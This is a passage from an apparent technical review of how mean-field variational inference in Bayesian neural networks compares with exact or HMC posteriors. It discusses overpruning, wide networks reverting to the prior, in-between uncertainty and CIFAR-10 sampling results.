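The gap depends on φ, so it acts as an extra penalty on learning from the data. A constant gap, such as the one from well-separated copies of a posterior peak, would do no harm. Moving from the optimum to the distribution with exact predictions reduces function error by 2.98 nats but increases the gap by 9.61 nats. The gap also grows in proportion to K − 1. When ȳ = 1 and K ≥ 55, the distribution with exact predictions has a lower ELBO than the prior, which ignores the data.

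Permutations can also produce a varying gap, because the copies of a peak may overlap. Kurle and colleagues note that this gap also falls to zero when the approximation reverts to the prior.

In a real network, every unit receives a weighted sum of the activations below it, so at any one data point its incoming weights can also change in some directions without changing the sum. But translation invariance holds only for the inputs in the training set, and in this respect the linear model is easier than a real problem. Suppose the ten-weight model has to predict at a new input with five entries of +1 and five of −1. The data contain no information about that output, so its exact variance equals the prior's, 1. The mean-field optimum gives 0.0909, and the distribution that matched the exact variance at the training input gives 0.0099, so both are severely overconfident at this one.

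### Overpruning

The linear model does not show whether something similar happens in a network with hidden units and ordinary data. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared three variational families on six small regression datasets, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. The first family is Gaussian weight noise, with one fixed variance for the weights and one for the biases, which they tuned on held-out data. The second is the usual mean-field family with learned variances, and the third adds all the correlations within each layer. Each family contains the one before it, so a richer family can reach at least as high an ELBO under the same prior.

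The average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) went mostly the other way:

| Dataset | Fixed variances | Mean-field | Correlated within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 |
| Energy | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Power | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| Yacht | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

The correlated family clearly did worst on five datasets and about equally well on wine. The evidence that fixed variances beat the mean-field family is much weaker, since their advantage was large only on yacht and the mean-field family won on concrete. Trippe and Turner could not use the local reparameterisation trick, which reduces gradient noise, for the correlated family as they did for the other two, and they suggest this as a possible explanation for its poor results. In the linear model, a Gaussian with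 all correlations would recover the exact posterior, so those results may be due more to optimisation than to the correlations. Trippe and Turner also tuned the prior separately for each family, so the ELBOs are not comparable.

Trippe and Turner also examined a single mean-field fit to the Boston housing data. The objective improved steadily during training, but the log-likelihood of the averaged predictions improved at first and then got worse on both the training and test data, which indicates underfitting. By the end, 39 of the 50 hidden units had an output weight concentrated tightly around zero and incoming weights whose distributions matched the prior, so effectively only the other 11 units contributed to the predictions. Trippe and Turner call this overpruning.

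The two terms of the ELBO explain why units are silenced. A unit whose output weight is zero has no effect on the predictions, so its incoming weights can return to the prior without worsening the fit, and they then add nothing to the KL penalty. The remaining penalty comes from concentrating the output weight, which adds about 4.1 nats for a standard deviation of 0.01 under a standard normal prior, however many inputs the unit has. An active unit on the Boston data also incurs a penalty for what it learns in its 13 input weights. Leaving the output weight at its prior spread would remove the last 4.1 nats, but every idle unit would then add noise to the output. An exact posterior cancels much of that noise through correlations, as in the linear model, but a mean-field distribution cannot, so silencing the unit is the best option under the ELBO.

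Trippe and Turner then ruled out two other explanations, bad initialisation and a wrong model. They generated data from a network with weights drawn from the prior, and started the mean-field approximation at those true weights with a small variance. Units still dropped out as training widened the distribution, and the fitted functions consisted of a few steps, one for each surviving tanh unit. Pruning was less severe with 100 data points than with 5 or 25. With so little data, the posterior over most output weights should be very wide, but the approximation concentrated them near zero.

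Incoming weights that match the prior are a symptom only when the output weight is certain to be zero. Kobialka and colleagues found that exact posteriors of very redundant networks also leave most weights close to the prior.

Blundell and colleagues had presented a related effect as an advantage. They could delete 98 per cent of the weights of a variational network for handwritten digits, and the test error rose only from 1.24 to 1.39 per cent. Trippe and Turner regard such compressibility as a defect of VI. The two views are compatible, because a network with most of its units switched off can still classify easy images accurately while misstating its uncertainty.

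### Wide networks that revert to the prior

With enough hidden units, the optimal approximation can ignore the data completely. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove this for fully connected networks of any depth under the following assumptions:

- The weights have independent standard normal priors, and each layer after the first divides its input by the square root of the width M, so that the prior over functions settles down as M grows.
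- The activation function is odd and Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. Linear and tanh units qualify, and a more general version of the theorem covers the sigmoid, which is odd up to a constant.
- The noise is Gaussian with a constant variance.
- The dataset stays fixed while M goes to infinity.

Under these conditions, the predictions of any optimal mean-field distribution converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior's predictions instead converge to those of a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) conditioned on the data.

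The proof has three steps. First, for a given KL divergence between q and the prior, the mean and variance of the output can differ from their prior values by at most an amount proportional to 1/√M. Second, the KL divergence at the optimum has an upper bound that does not depend on M. The optimum must have at least as high an ELBO as the prior, so its KL divergence cannot exceed its improvement in fit over the prior, which is finite for a finite dataset. For Gaussian noise, Kurle and colleagues give the bound as the sum over data points of (σ_f² + y²)/(2σy²), where σ_f² is the output variance under the prior. Ten observations with y = 1, σ_f² = 1 and σy² = 0.1 give a bound of 100 nats. Third, the fit under Gaussian noise depends only on the mean and variance of the output. As M grows, both approach their prior values, so the improvement in fit goes to zero, and so does the KL divergence.

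The first step can be seen in a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + v_M u_M)x/√M. Under a mean-field distribution, the mean of each product is the product of the means, so a mean output of 1 at x = 1 requires these products to sum to √M. Giving a weight a mean of m adds at least m²/2 nats to the KL divergence from the prior. Since (m² + n²)/2 is never smaller than |mn|, the total is at least √M nats. At M = 10,000 that is 100 nats, which uses up the whole allowance in the example above. The exact posterior avoids this penalty through small covariances between the two weights in each unit, as in the linear network of Kobialka and colleagues.

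This also explains why the mean is preserved in the regression of Kurle and colleagues, which has no hidden layer and no products of weights. Shifting all K weights by ȳ adds a total of ȳ²/(2σ0²) nats to the KL term for any K, so the better fit to the data can always outweigh it.

The bounds are far too loose to apply to ordinary networks, as Coker and colleagues acknowledge. For a network with one hidden layer, inputs of typical size 1 and a KL divergence of 100 nats, their bound guarantees a mean within 0.1 of the prior mean only above about 890,000 hidden units. In practice, the mean collapses at much smaller widths. On a dataset of two points with targets −1 and +1, trained networks with more than about 1,000 tanh units had a predictive mean within roughly 0.01 of zero. The test error of tanh networks also rose with width on real datasets, including concrete strength.

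The theorem requires an odd activation function. If the incoming weights keep their prior, the average activation of a tanh unit is zero at every input, while that of a ReLU unit is positive and depends on the input. Giving each of the M output weights a mean of 1/√M then produces a non-constant mean function and adds only half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior, regardless of width. Coker and colleagues placed a dataset close to that function and proved that the optimal ReLU network does not revert to the prior mean there. This result applies only to particular datasets. On the two-point dataset, a ReLU network about four million units wide stayed close to the prior. On their other datasets, ReLU networks also fit worse as width increased, whether or not they clearly approached the prior.

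For classification with a logistic likelihood, Coker and colleagues prove that the mean and variance of the network's output revert to their prior values, but they only conjecture that the full distribution converges. Their guarantee also requires the width M to grow faster than N^(L+1), where N is the number of training points and L is the number of hidden layers, so it does not cover a network whose training set grows in proportion to its width.

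The theorem also does not rule out good distributions within the mean-field family. Farquhar and colleagues argue that with at least two hidden layers, the family contains distributions whose predictions come arbitrarily close to the correct ones. Kurle and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing out that such distributions can exist without maximising the ELBO.

### Reweighting the KL term

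In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Majewski and colleagues (2022) study how much to shrink an overly strong KL penalty in networks with one hidden layer of M units. They first show that if the penalty is not reduced, the optimal mean-field distribution converges to the prior as M grows. This result holds for ReLU as well as odd activations, and for classification as well as regression.

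The wider scope is partly due to how they scale the network. Huix and colleagues divide the output by M, whereas Coker and colleagues divide by √M. If the weights are independent with fixed variance, dividing by M makes the prior variance of the output shrink in proportion to 1/M, so the prior for a very wide network concentrates on outputs near zero. The exact posterior would revert to the prior in the same limit, because the likelihood is almost the same for nearly all networks under the prior. The proposition of Huix and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence against the mean-field approximation than the theorem of Coker and colleagues, where the exact posterior does learn from the data.

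Huix and colleagues propose multiplying the KL term by τN/M, where N is the number of data points, M is the number of hidden units and τ is a constant. The data-fit term and the KL term then stay in balance as the network widens, and the ELBO approaches a well-defined limit. In that limit, the loss depends on the average output of the units, and the spread between sampled networks disappears. They note that this amounts to ordinary training with an unusual regulariser, and they advise caution in interpreting its output as Bayesian uncertainty.

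In the linear model, multiplying the KL term by 1/K restores the function variance to exactly 0.0099 and, at K = 10, moves the mean only from 0.990ȳ to 0.999ȳ. This kind of sharpening can therefore correct excess variance that the approximation itself created. But it also narrows the weights further, to a variance of 0.099, and worsens the overconfidence on other inputs.

### Accounting for the redundancy or removing it

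A more principled correction subtracts the invariance gap from the KL term without changing that term's weight. In the linear model this recovers the exact predictions from a mean-field distribution, because it is equivalent to maximising the ELBO of q_mix and then predicting with q₀. For layered networks, Kurle and colleagues sketch a layer-by-layer procedure, but they have not found an efficient way to compute the gap, and they ran no experiments with trained networks.

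*Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* handles permutation symmetry by replacing a mean-field distribution with its average over all orderings of the hidden units. The average fits the posterior strictly better. Reordering units leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only the KL term of the ELBO has to change. That term now involves a mixture with M! components, too many to sum, so the paper derives an estimator for it. Training with the new KL term changes the predictions, because the approximation no longer gains an advantage by settling between two equivalent peaks of the posterior.

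A small experiment in the same paper shows when that advantage arises. The target was an equal mixture of two Gaussians with unit variance, and the approximation was a single Gaussian that started on one of them. When the two centres were less than about five standard deviations apart, optimisation moved the approximation to the midpoint and widened it. Beyond that distance, it stayed on one peak. In Bayesian neural networks, the symmetrised version gave better predictions and a higher ELBO than standard mean-field VI. The method handles only permutations, and the paper leaves out rescaling and data-dependent symmetries, which include the translations in the linear model.

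Other researchers change the network so that fewer equivalent weight settings exist. Kobialka and colleagues list several proposals. One sorts the hidden units by their biases, which leaves only one allowed ordering. Others break the equivalence between units by giving each parameter its own fixed offset or by adding skip connections. These designs also target permutations, but a network with no interchangeable units can still have far more weights than its data determine.

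Kurle and colleagues also cite a method that keeps point estimates for the weight matrices and places variational distributions only on a few multiplicative factors that perturb them, so training has no redundant directions to penalise. They report that restricted approximations of this sort perform as well as richer ones or better. But such a restriction can lose uncertainty away from the training data. In the linear model, an approximation that is random only along the sum of the weights, and fixed in the other nine directions, would be exact on the training input, but at the input with five entries of +1 and five of −1 its variance would be zero instead of the correct 1.

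## Two clusters of data with a gap between them: what shallow and deep networks can express

In the linear model, the best mean-field distribution was too uncertain at the training input and far too confident at an input unlike it. Regression on two clusters of data tests whether non-linear networks have a similar fault. Many curves pass through both clusters but diverge in the gap, so a good Bayesian network should be confident at the clusters and much less confident between them. Researchers call this extra uncertainty in the gap "in-between uncertainty".

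Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran this test on noisy samples from a sine wave with a network of 50 tanh units. Mean-field VI gave error bars about as wide in the gap as at the clusters. The error bars from HMC widened in the gap. So did those from VI with a Gaussian that included all correlations between weights, although they were slightly too wide at the clusters.

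A network with a single ReLU unit shows why correlations between parameters matter. Let f(x) = s·max(0, x − k), which is zero up to a kink at k and then rises with slope s. Suppose there are many observations at the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Any kink between −1 and 1 fits them if s = 1/(1 − k), so a kink at 0 needs a slope of 1 and a kink at 0.5 needs a slope of 2. These two curves agree at both clusters but differ by 0.5 at x = 0.5. An exact posterior can include both, because k and s can vary together. Under a mean-field distribution they vary independently, so any uncertainty about k also makes f(1) uncertain, even though the data tightly constrain it. Foong and colleagues make this argument with two hidden units. VI must then either fit the data badly or shrink the variances, and in practice it switches off hidden units, which leaves fewer variances to shrink.

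### A limit on networks with one hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a general limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and an independent Gaussian distribution for every weight and bias. Take two inputs p and q on a line through the origin, and a point r between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

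Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The same bound holds on a line that crosses one of the planes x_d = 0 at right angles, when r is closer to the plane than both p and q. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.14 at r, no matter how wide the gap is.

To see why, write the network as f(x) = Σ wᵢ ψ(aᵢ(x)) + b, where ψ is the ReLU function, aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i and wᵢ is its output weight. The variance of f is the sum of two parts, one due to the output weights and bias and the other due to the input weights.

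1. Hold the input weights fixed. The output weights are independent, so their variances add up to Σ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b). Each squared term is zero on one side of the unit's kink and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. Sums and averages of convex functions are also convex, and a convex function on a segment never exceeds its larger end value.
2. Now let the input weights vary and replace the output weights by their means. The units are independent, so this part is Σ E[wᵢ]² Var ψ(aᵢ(x)). Along the line, aᵢ(x) is Gaussian, its mean changes linearly, and its variance grows with distance from the origin. The variance of ψ(aᵢ) increases with both. At least one of p and q has a mean as high as that at r, and both have a higher variance, so the unit varies no more at r than at that end.
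3. Some units may vary most at p and others at q. Adding the units together therefore gives the sum of the two end variances as the bound, not the larger of them.

The first step would fail if the output weights were correlated, because negative covariances can cancel variance at the clusters and leave it in the gap. Foong and colleagues had tested this in 2019 by fixing the input weights and fitting only the output weights. Exact Bayesian regression, which keeps all the correlations between the output weights, gave in-between uncertainty, but a mean-field distribution over the same weights did not.

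Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch off random units at prediction time and averages several passes through the network. Some researchers interpret it as a form of VI. If dropout does not switch off any inputs, the input weights are not random, so only the convex part of the variance remains. The variance in the gap then cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends.

These limits follow from the approximating family alone, so a better prior or optimiser cannot remove them. Foong and colleagues also set aside the ELBO and trained 50-unit networks to reproduce a target variance with a bump in the middle. Both families gave too little variance near the origin and too much further out.

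The bound is less restrictive with many inputs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that for a whole region, rather than a line, the bound is the sum of the variances at all the corners of a box. With ten inputs, the box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be about a thousand times the average at the corners. The theorem also depends on where the origin lies, although Foong and colleagues found similar behaviour on lines between random points.

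### Evidence that exact inference widens in the gap

A convex variance does not always mean that inference has gone wrong, since exact Bayesian linear regression has one too. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the approximations with two references for the network's exact posterior, HMC and exact inference in the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. On a dataset with two inputs and two clusters, the two references gave almost the same predictions for a network of 50 ReLU units, with a much larger standard deviation near the origin than at the clusters. Mean-field VI and Monte Carlo dropout gave predictions that were as confident between the clusters as at the clusters themselves.

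With a standard normal prior on every weight, the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, far too large for normalised data. Foong and colleagues avoided this by scaling the prior variances by layer width, so the references represent a sensible model and the comparison is meaningful.

In their 2019 paper, Foong and colleagues also looked for the problem in nine standard regression datasets. The usual benchmark picks test points at random, so most of them resemble training points. Foong and colleagues instead sorted each dataset by one input variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest, and repeated this for every input variable. Mean-field VI performed comparably to the best alternative on seven of the datasets but failed badly on the other two, energy and naval. The table gives average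 test log-likelihoods for networks with one layer of 50 tanh units (higher is better).

| | Energy, random test points | Energy, middle third | Naval, random test points | Naval, middle third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field VI | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| VI with all correlations | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

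Linearised Laplace is a Laplace approximation that keeps all correlations between weights and replaces the network with its linear approximation at the trained solution. For a Gaussian prediction, a drop in score from 5.8 to −385 corresponds to errors of about 28 predicted standard deviations. Scores on the energy dataset vary greatly between splits (the standard error for mean-field VI is 59), but the difference on naval is clear. Mean-field VI was no safer on naval than ordinary training. Foong and colleagues recommend linearised Laplace because it was the only method that both did well on random test points and avoided the worst failures, though its score on naval still fell by 22 nats per test point.

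### Choosing which data to collect

Overconfidence in the gap matters most when a model's uncertainty guides decisions, as in active learning, where the model selects which data points should be labelled. Foong and colleagues tested this on the naval dataset, which has 14 inputs and 11,934 points. Each model started with five random labelled points. At each of 50 steps, it added the point with the highest predictive variance and was retrained. The table shows the final root-mean-square test error. Always predicting the mean would score about 1.

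| Method | Choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | by variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process | random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field VI | by variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field VI | random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | by variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

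With one hidden layer, choosing points by variance made mean-field VI about six times worse than choosing them at random. The naval data form clusters at different distances from the origin, and mean-field VI kept choosing points from the outer clusters and none from those nearest the origin, as the theorem would suggest. With four layers, choosing by variance did about as well as choosing at random, whereas it cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three. Part of the remaining difference comes from the fit itself, since mean-field VI was also worse than the Gaussian process when the points were chosen at random.

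### What a second hidden layer makes possible

Deeper networks do not have this limit. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers and mean-field Gaussian weights can match any continuous mean function g(x) and any continuous, non-negative variance function h(x) to any accuracy on a bounded region. Their construction has two units in the second hidden layer. With almost no randomness in the earlier weights, the first unit can compute g(x), shifted to keep it positive, and the second can compute √h(x). The first unit's output weight is nearly fixed at 1, and the second's has mean 0 and variance 1. Once the output bias removes the shift, the output has mean g(x) and variance h(x). A similar result holds for Monte Carlo dropout, but not if dropout also applies to the inputs.

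Farquhar and colleagues extend the result from the mean and variance to the whole predictive distribution. They pass a random number z through the first hidden layer along with the input x, and use the rest of the network to compute the value below which a fraction z of the exact predictive distribution at x lies. With enough units, the distribution of the output matches any well-behaved posterior predictive as closely as desired.

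Both constructions show that it is possible to match the prediction at each input separately, but they do not reproduce the posterior over functions. They draw essentially one random number per sampled network. In Foong and colleagues' construction, a curve that is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean at one input is therefore 1.5 above at every other input too. Curves from an exact posterior can rise in one part of the gap and dip in another.

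### How independent weights produce correlations

Farquhar and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect depth to help. In a linear network, the product of the weight matrices determines the function, and the entries of this product can be correlated even if all the weights are independent.

A linear network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of a single unit has a product matrix with entries m_ij = a_i c_j, where c_j is the weight from input j and a_i is the weight to output i. A second single-unit hidden layer adds a weight b between the two hidden units, so m_ij = a_i b c_j. If the weights are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 0.1, then each has an expected square of 1.1, and the covariance of m₁₁ and m₁₂ in the deeper network is E[a₁²]E[b²] − 1 = 1.1² − 1 = 0.21.

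| | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of m₁₁ | 0.21 | 0.331 |
| Covariance of m₁₁ and m₁₂ (same output) | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Covariance of m₁₁ and m₂₂ (different input and output) | 0 | 0.1 |

Entries that share neither an input nor an output are uncorrelated in the shallower network. In the deeper one, such entries both contain b, so every pair is correlated. If c₂ had mean −1, the covariance of m₁₁ and m₁₂ would be −0.21, so correlations can also be negative. Farquhar and colleagues prove that three weight matrices are enough to make every pair of entries correlated in networks of any width.

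They also show that this family includes the matrix-variate Gaussian, which researchers often use as a richer alternative to the mean-field approximation. Let M = ABC, where A and C are fixed matrices and the entries of B are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Then M is Gaussian, and

Cov(m_ij, m_kl) = (AAᵀ)_ik (CᵀC)_jl

so A sets the correlations between rows and C those between columns. Not every covariance is possible, however. Three 50 × 50 mean-field matrices have 15,000 parameters, whereas a single 50 × 50 matrix with all correlations has more than three million.

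A non-linear network with piecewise-linear activations is linear in a small region around any input, so it has a local product matrix there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the entries of this matrix can all be correlated, provided that the activation is never exactly zero over a whole range. ReLU fails this condition, but they expect the result to hold for it in practice. However, the local matrix describes the function only near one input. The two-cluster test depends on how the variance changes between regions, and the local result implies nothing about that change.

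*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) turns the same idea into a practical method by replacing each weight matrix with a product of two thinner matrices with independent weights. The entries of the product are correlated, and a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 needs distributions over 1,000 numbers instead of 10,000.

### Experiments with deeper networks

Farquhar and colleagues used HMC to test whether posteriors themselves become closer to mean-field as networks deepen. They used networks that had to separate two interlocking crescents of points, varying the number of hidden layers from one to ten and adjusting the width to keep about 1,000 weights. They fitted two Gaussians to each set of samples, one with all correlations between weights and one with none, and measured how much worse the second fit. The difference was large with one hidden layer and fell rapidly with depth, by both KL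 divergence and distance from the samples.

Several features of the experiment weaken this result:

- Every chain started at a solution found by mean-field VI, so the samples probably came from parts of the posterior that suit a mean-field approximation.
- Each run kept 1,000 samples. That is too few to determine the correlations among 1,000 weights, so the Gaussian with all correlations is itself uncertain.
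- The accuracy of the sampled ReLU networks fell from 99.1 per cent with three hidden layers to 74.6 per cent with ten, and Farquhar and colleagues regard the deepest results as less reliable.
- The test measures only what the mean-field restriction adds to the error of a Gaussian. Both Gaussians could be poor approximations.

They also trained small networks by VI on the Iris flower data. With one hidden layer, including all correlations gave better predictions, but with more layers the mean-field networks caught up. The layers had only four units, and the comparison used the best ten of 100 runs for each method because training often failed.

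Farquhar and colleagues collected published results for large networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. VOGN is a training method for mean-field VI, and Noisy K-FAC uses a matrix-variate Gaussian. SWAG is the Gaussian fit that Laurent and colleagues also used.

| Network | Method | Correlations | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | none | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
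| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | matrix-variate | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | none | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | low-rank | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | none | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | low-rank | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

Accuracy and NLL are close throughout, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that correlations matter much less in large models. Calibration supports this conclusion less well, because the ECE of SWAG without correlations is about twice as high. VOGN beats Noisy K-FAC on all three scores, but the two use different training algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlations. SWAG is not VI, so its results are evidence of what a diagonal Gaussian can do, not of what maximising the ELBO would find. All of these test images also resemble the training images, and the naval data showed that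 a model can score well on such points and still fail in a gap.

### What the family contains and what VI selects

The two groups' theorems are compatible, although the groups seem to disagree about whether depth fixes the mean-field approximation. Foong and colleagues separate the requirement that the family contain a good approximation from the requirement that the method select it. With one hidden layer, the family may not contain a good approximation. With two or more it does, but VI selects the member with the highest ELBO, which may be a different one.

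The constructions used in the proof score poorly on the ELBO because they need many weights with almost no variance. Each weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.1 nats to the KL term, as with the silenced output weights in overpruning. If the fixed matrices A and C in the matrix-variate example are 50 × 50 and their weights have this standard deviation, together they add more than 20,000 nats. A distribution that predicts worse in the gap but keeps these weights closer to the prior can easily score higher, especially since the ELBO includes no data from the gap. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that small variances and very wide layers may both lead to a low ELBO, and that their theorem does not show that VI will find the good distribution.

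Foong and colleagues tested VI in networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units. At 300 points along the line through the two clusters, they divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the approximation's, so a ratio of 10 means the approximation is ten times too confident. HMC, which they could run only with one and two hidden layers, agreed closely with the Gaussian process. Mean-field VI and Monte Carlo dropout were often about ten times too confident in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that mean-field VI has the same two errors in linear regression. It is too uncertain on average at inputs like the training data and must be too confident in other directions.

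The ELBO is at least partly responsible for the lack of in-between uncertainty in deep networks. Foong and colleagues first trained the mean-field distribution to match the mean and variance of a reference with in-between uncertainty, and then switched to maximising the ELBO. The in-between uncertainty disappeared. If the only problem had been that the optimiser couldn't find a good solution, it should have stayed at one when started there.

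Farquhar and colleagues give an apparent counterexample, a network with three hidden layers of 100 units that was less certain between two clusters than at them, though still not as uncertain as HMC. But they rebalanced the prior and the data by searching for a temperature between 0.1 and 100, and chose 65, whereas the standard ELBO has a temperature of 1. This single training run confirms that the variational family contains such distributions, but does not show that ordinary VI finds them.

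The remaining disagreement is about scale. Farquhar and colleagues object that Foong and colleagues used small networks with few data points and few inputs, whereas practitioners mostly use mean-field VI on large classification problems. The one-layer theorem applies to each raw output of a classifier but does not determine how uncertain the final choice of class is. Foong and colleagues respond that the two papers use different criteria. Farquhar and colleagues rely on classification benchmarks and distances between weight distributions, whereas Foong and colleagues compare predictions with those of the exact posterior under the same prior, without changing the temperature. Nobody had exact posterior predictions for the large networks, so neither side could settle the question there. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that mean-field approximations tend to have unstable training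 and poor calibration in modern deep networks, and proposes a family with correlations instead.

### Depth and sampling in a 2025 comparison

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared mean-field VI with HMC on networks with one to six hidden layers of 20 units, trained on 500 noisy observations of the curve sin(10x)x². They measured prediction error and coverage (the share of test values that fall inside the model's 95 per cent intervals).

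With ReLU units, both scores improved with depth for mean-field VI, while HMC got worse. With sigmoid units, VI followed a similar pattern except for a sharp drop at five layers, and HMC did not improve. Sheinkman and Wade conclude that mean-field VI with ReLU units overtakes sampling in its balance of accuracy and uncertainty as networks get deeper. VI was also much faster. Going from one layer to six made HMC more than 15 times slower with ReLU units and more than 30 times slower with sigmoid units, and even with one layer of 20 ReLU units, one HMC run took as long as 35 VI runs.

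HMC probably did not reach the exact posterior, so exact inference cannot explain why it got worse. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the chains explored the posterior poorly. They allowed HMC 1,000 warm-up steps and at most 4,000 samples at every depth, but gave VI 10,000 more optimisation steps for each added layer. The experiment therefore compares VI with HMC run for a fixed number of steps, probably too few for it to converge. This comparison is useful to a practitioner but leaves open how close either method came to the exact posterior.

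With one or two hidden layers, VI training worked only from random starting values, and with three or more it worked only from the prior mean. Some of the improvement may come from this change in starting point.

The depth experiment has no gap to test because its training data cover the whole input range. Sheinkman and Wade also tested inputs beyond both edges of the training range. There, deep ReLU networks trained by VI were almost as accurate as those sampled by HMC. Their intervals contained more of the true values, but this is a very low standard because HMC's contained almost none. In some regions without data, neither method became more uncertain when used with a one-layer ReLU network of 200 units.

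## CIFAR-10 against near-exact sampling: how far variational predictions are from the real posterior

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used HMC to closely approximate the exact posterior predictions of a residual network on CIFAR-10, then measured how far the predictions of less compute-intensive methods were from the HMC results. The dispute between Farquhar and colleagues and Foong and colleagues had lacked such a reference for a larger network. The HMC runs took far more compute than any practitioner would use.

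### How HMC draws its samples

HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum, simulates its motion across the surface for a fixed time, and proposes its final position as the next sample. A computer can only approximate this motion in small steps, using the gradient of the log posterior to update the momentum and the momentum to update the weights. With perfect simulation the particle's total energy would stay constant, so any change in energy measures the simulation error. HMC accepts the proposal with probability min(1, e^(−ΔE)), where ΔE is the increase in energy, and otherwise repeats the old weights. This Metropolis-Hastings correction guarantees that the samples follow the exact posterior if the chain runs for long enough.

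After a short slide, the new weights are almost the same as the old ones. If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction, the particle would swing back and forth with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on the random momentum, so each sample would be independent of the last. The researchers used this length, πα/2, and took the prior's standard deviation of 0.447 as α. Their samples supported this choice, since most weights had about the same spread as under the prior. Kobialka and colleagues also found this in very redundant networks. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, one slide takes 70,248 steps, and each step needs a gradient over the whole training set. Larger steps would require less computation, but the average acceptance probability fell from 72 per cent at this step size to 12.5 per cent at a step size fifty times larger.

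### The reference samples

The network was ResNet-20-FRN, a 20-layer residual network that replaces the usual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, which leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning. The researchers switched off data augmentation for a similar reason. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, a number that divides evenly among 512 of Google's TPU processors. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720 samples. Sampling took about 61 million passes over the training data, compared with 500 for ordinary training.

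Mean-field VI used the same prior as HMC, with variance 1/5, and the standard ELBO, without sharpening the posterior. The researchers started its means at the weights of a trained network and trained it for another 300 passes through the data. To predict, they averaged the predictions of 50 networks drawn from the fitted distribution. HMC used roughly 76,000 times as many passes as VI, even counting the passes that trained VI's starting network.

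To check convergence, the researchers computed R̂, which compares the variance of a quantity across all chains with its average variance within one chain. R̂ is close to 1 when the chains look alike and larger when each has stayed in its own region. About 91 per cent of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images had an R̂ below 1.1. Most weights were also below this threshold, but some had values so large that the chains were clearly sampling different distributions. Some of these failures may occur because equivalent hidden units are labelled differently in different chains.

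Although 91 per cent of the probabilities passed, the 9 per cent that failed could belong to anywhere from 9 to 90 per cent of the images, because each image has ten class probabilities. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, reanalysed the published samples and found that all three chains chose the same class on 90 per cent of the ordinary test images, but on less than 60 per cent for some kinds of corrupted image. For comparison, they built artificial chains by resampling the first chain, and these agreed on more than 94 per cent of images in every case. They conclude that each chain had missed part of the posterior predictive. The researchers who ran the chains found no sign of poor mixing in the predictions, but they concede that a sampler can always miss regions that contain most of the posterior.

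### How close variational predictions come

Two scores measure how closely a method's predictions match those of HMC. *Agreement* is the share of test images for which both give the same class the highest probability. *Total variation* also accounts for confidence. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over test images. If HMC gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer, and VI gives 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, the total variation for that image is 0.15.

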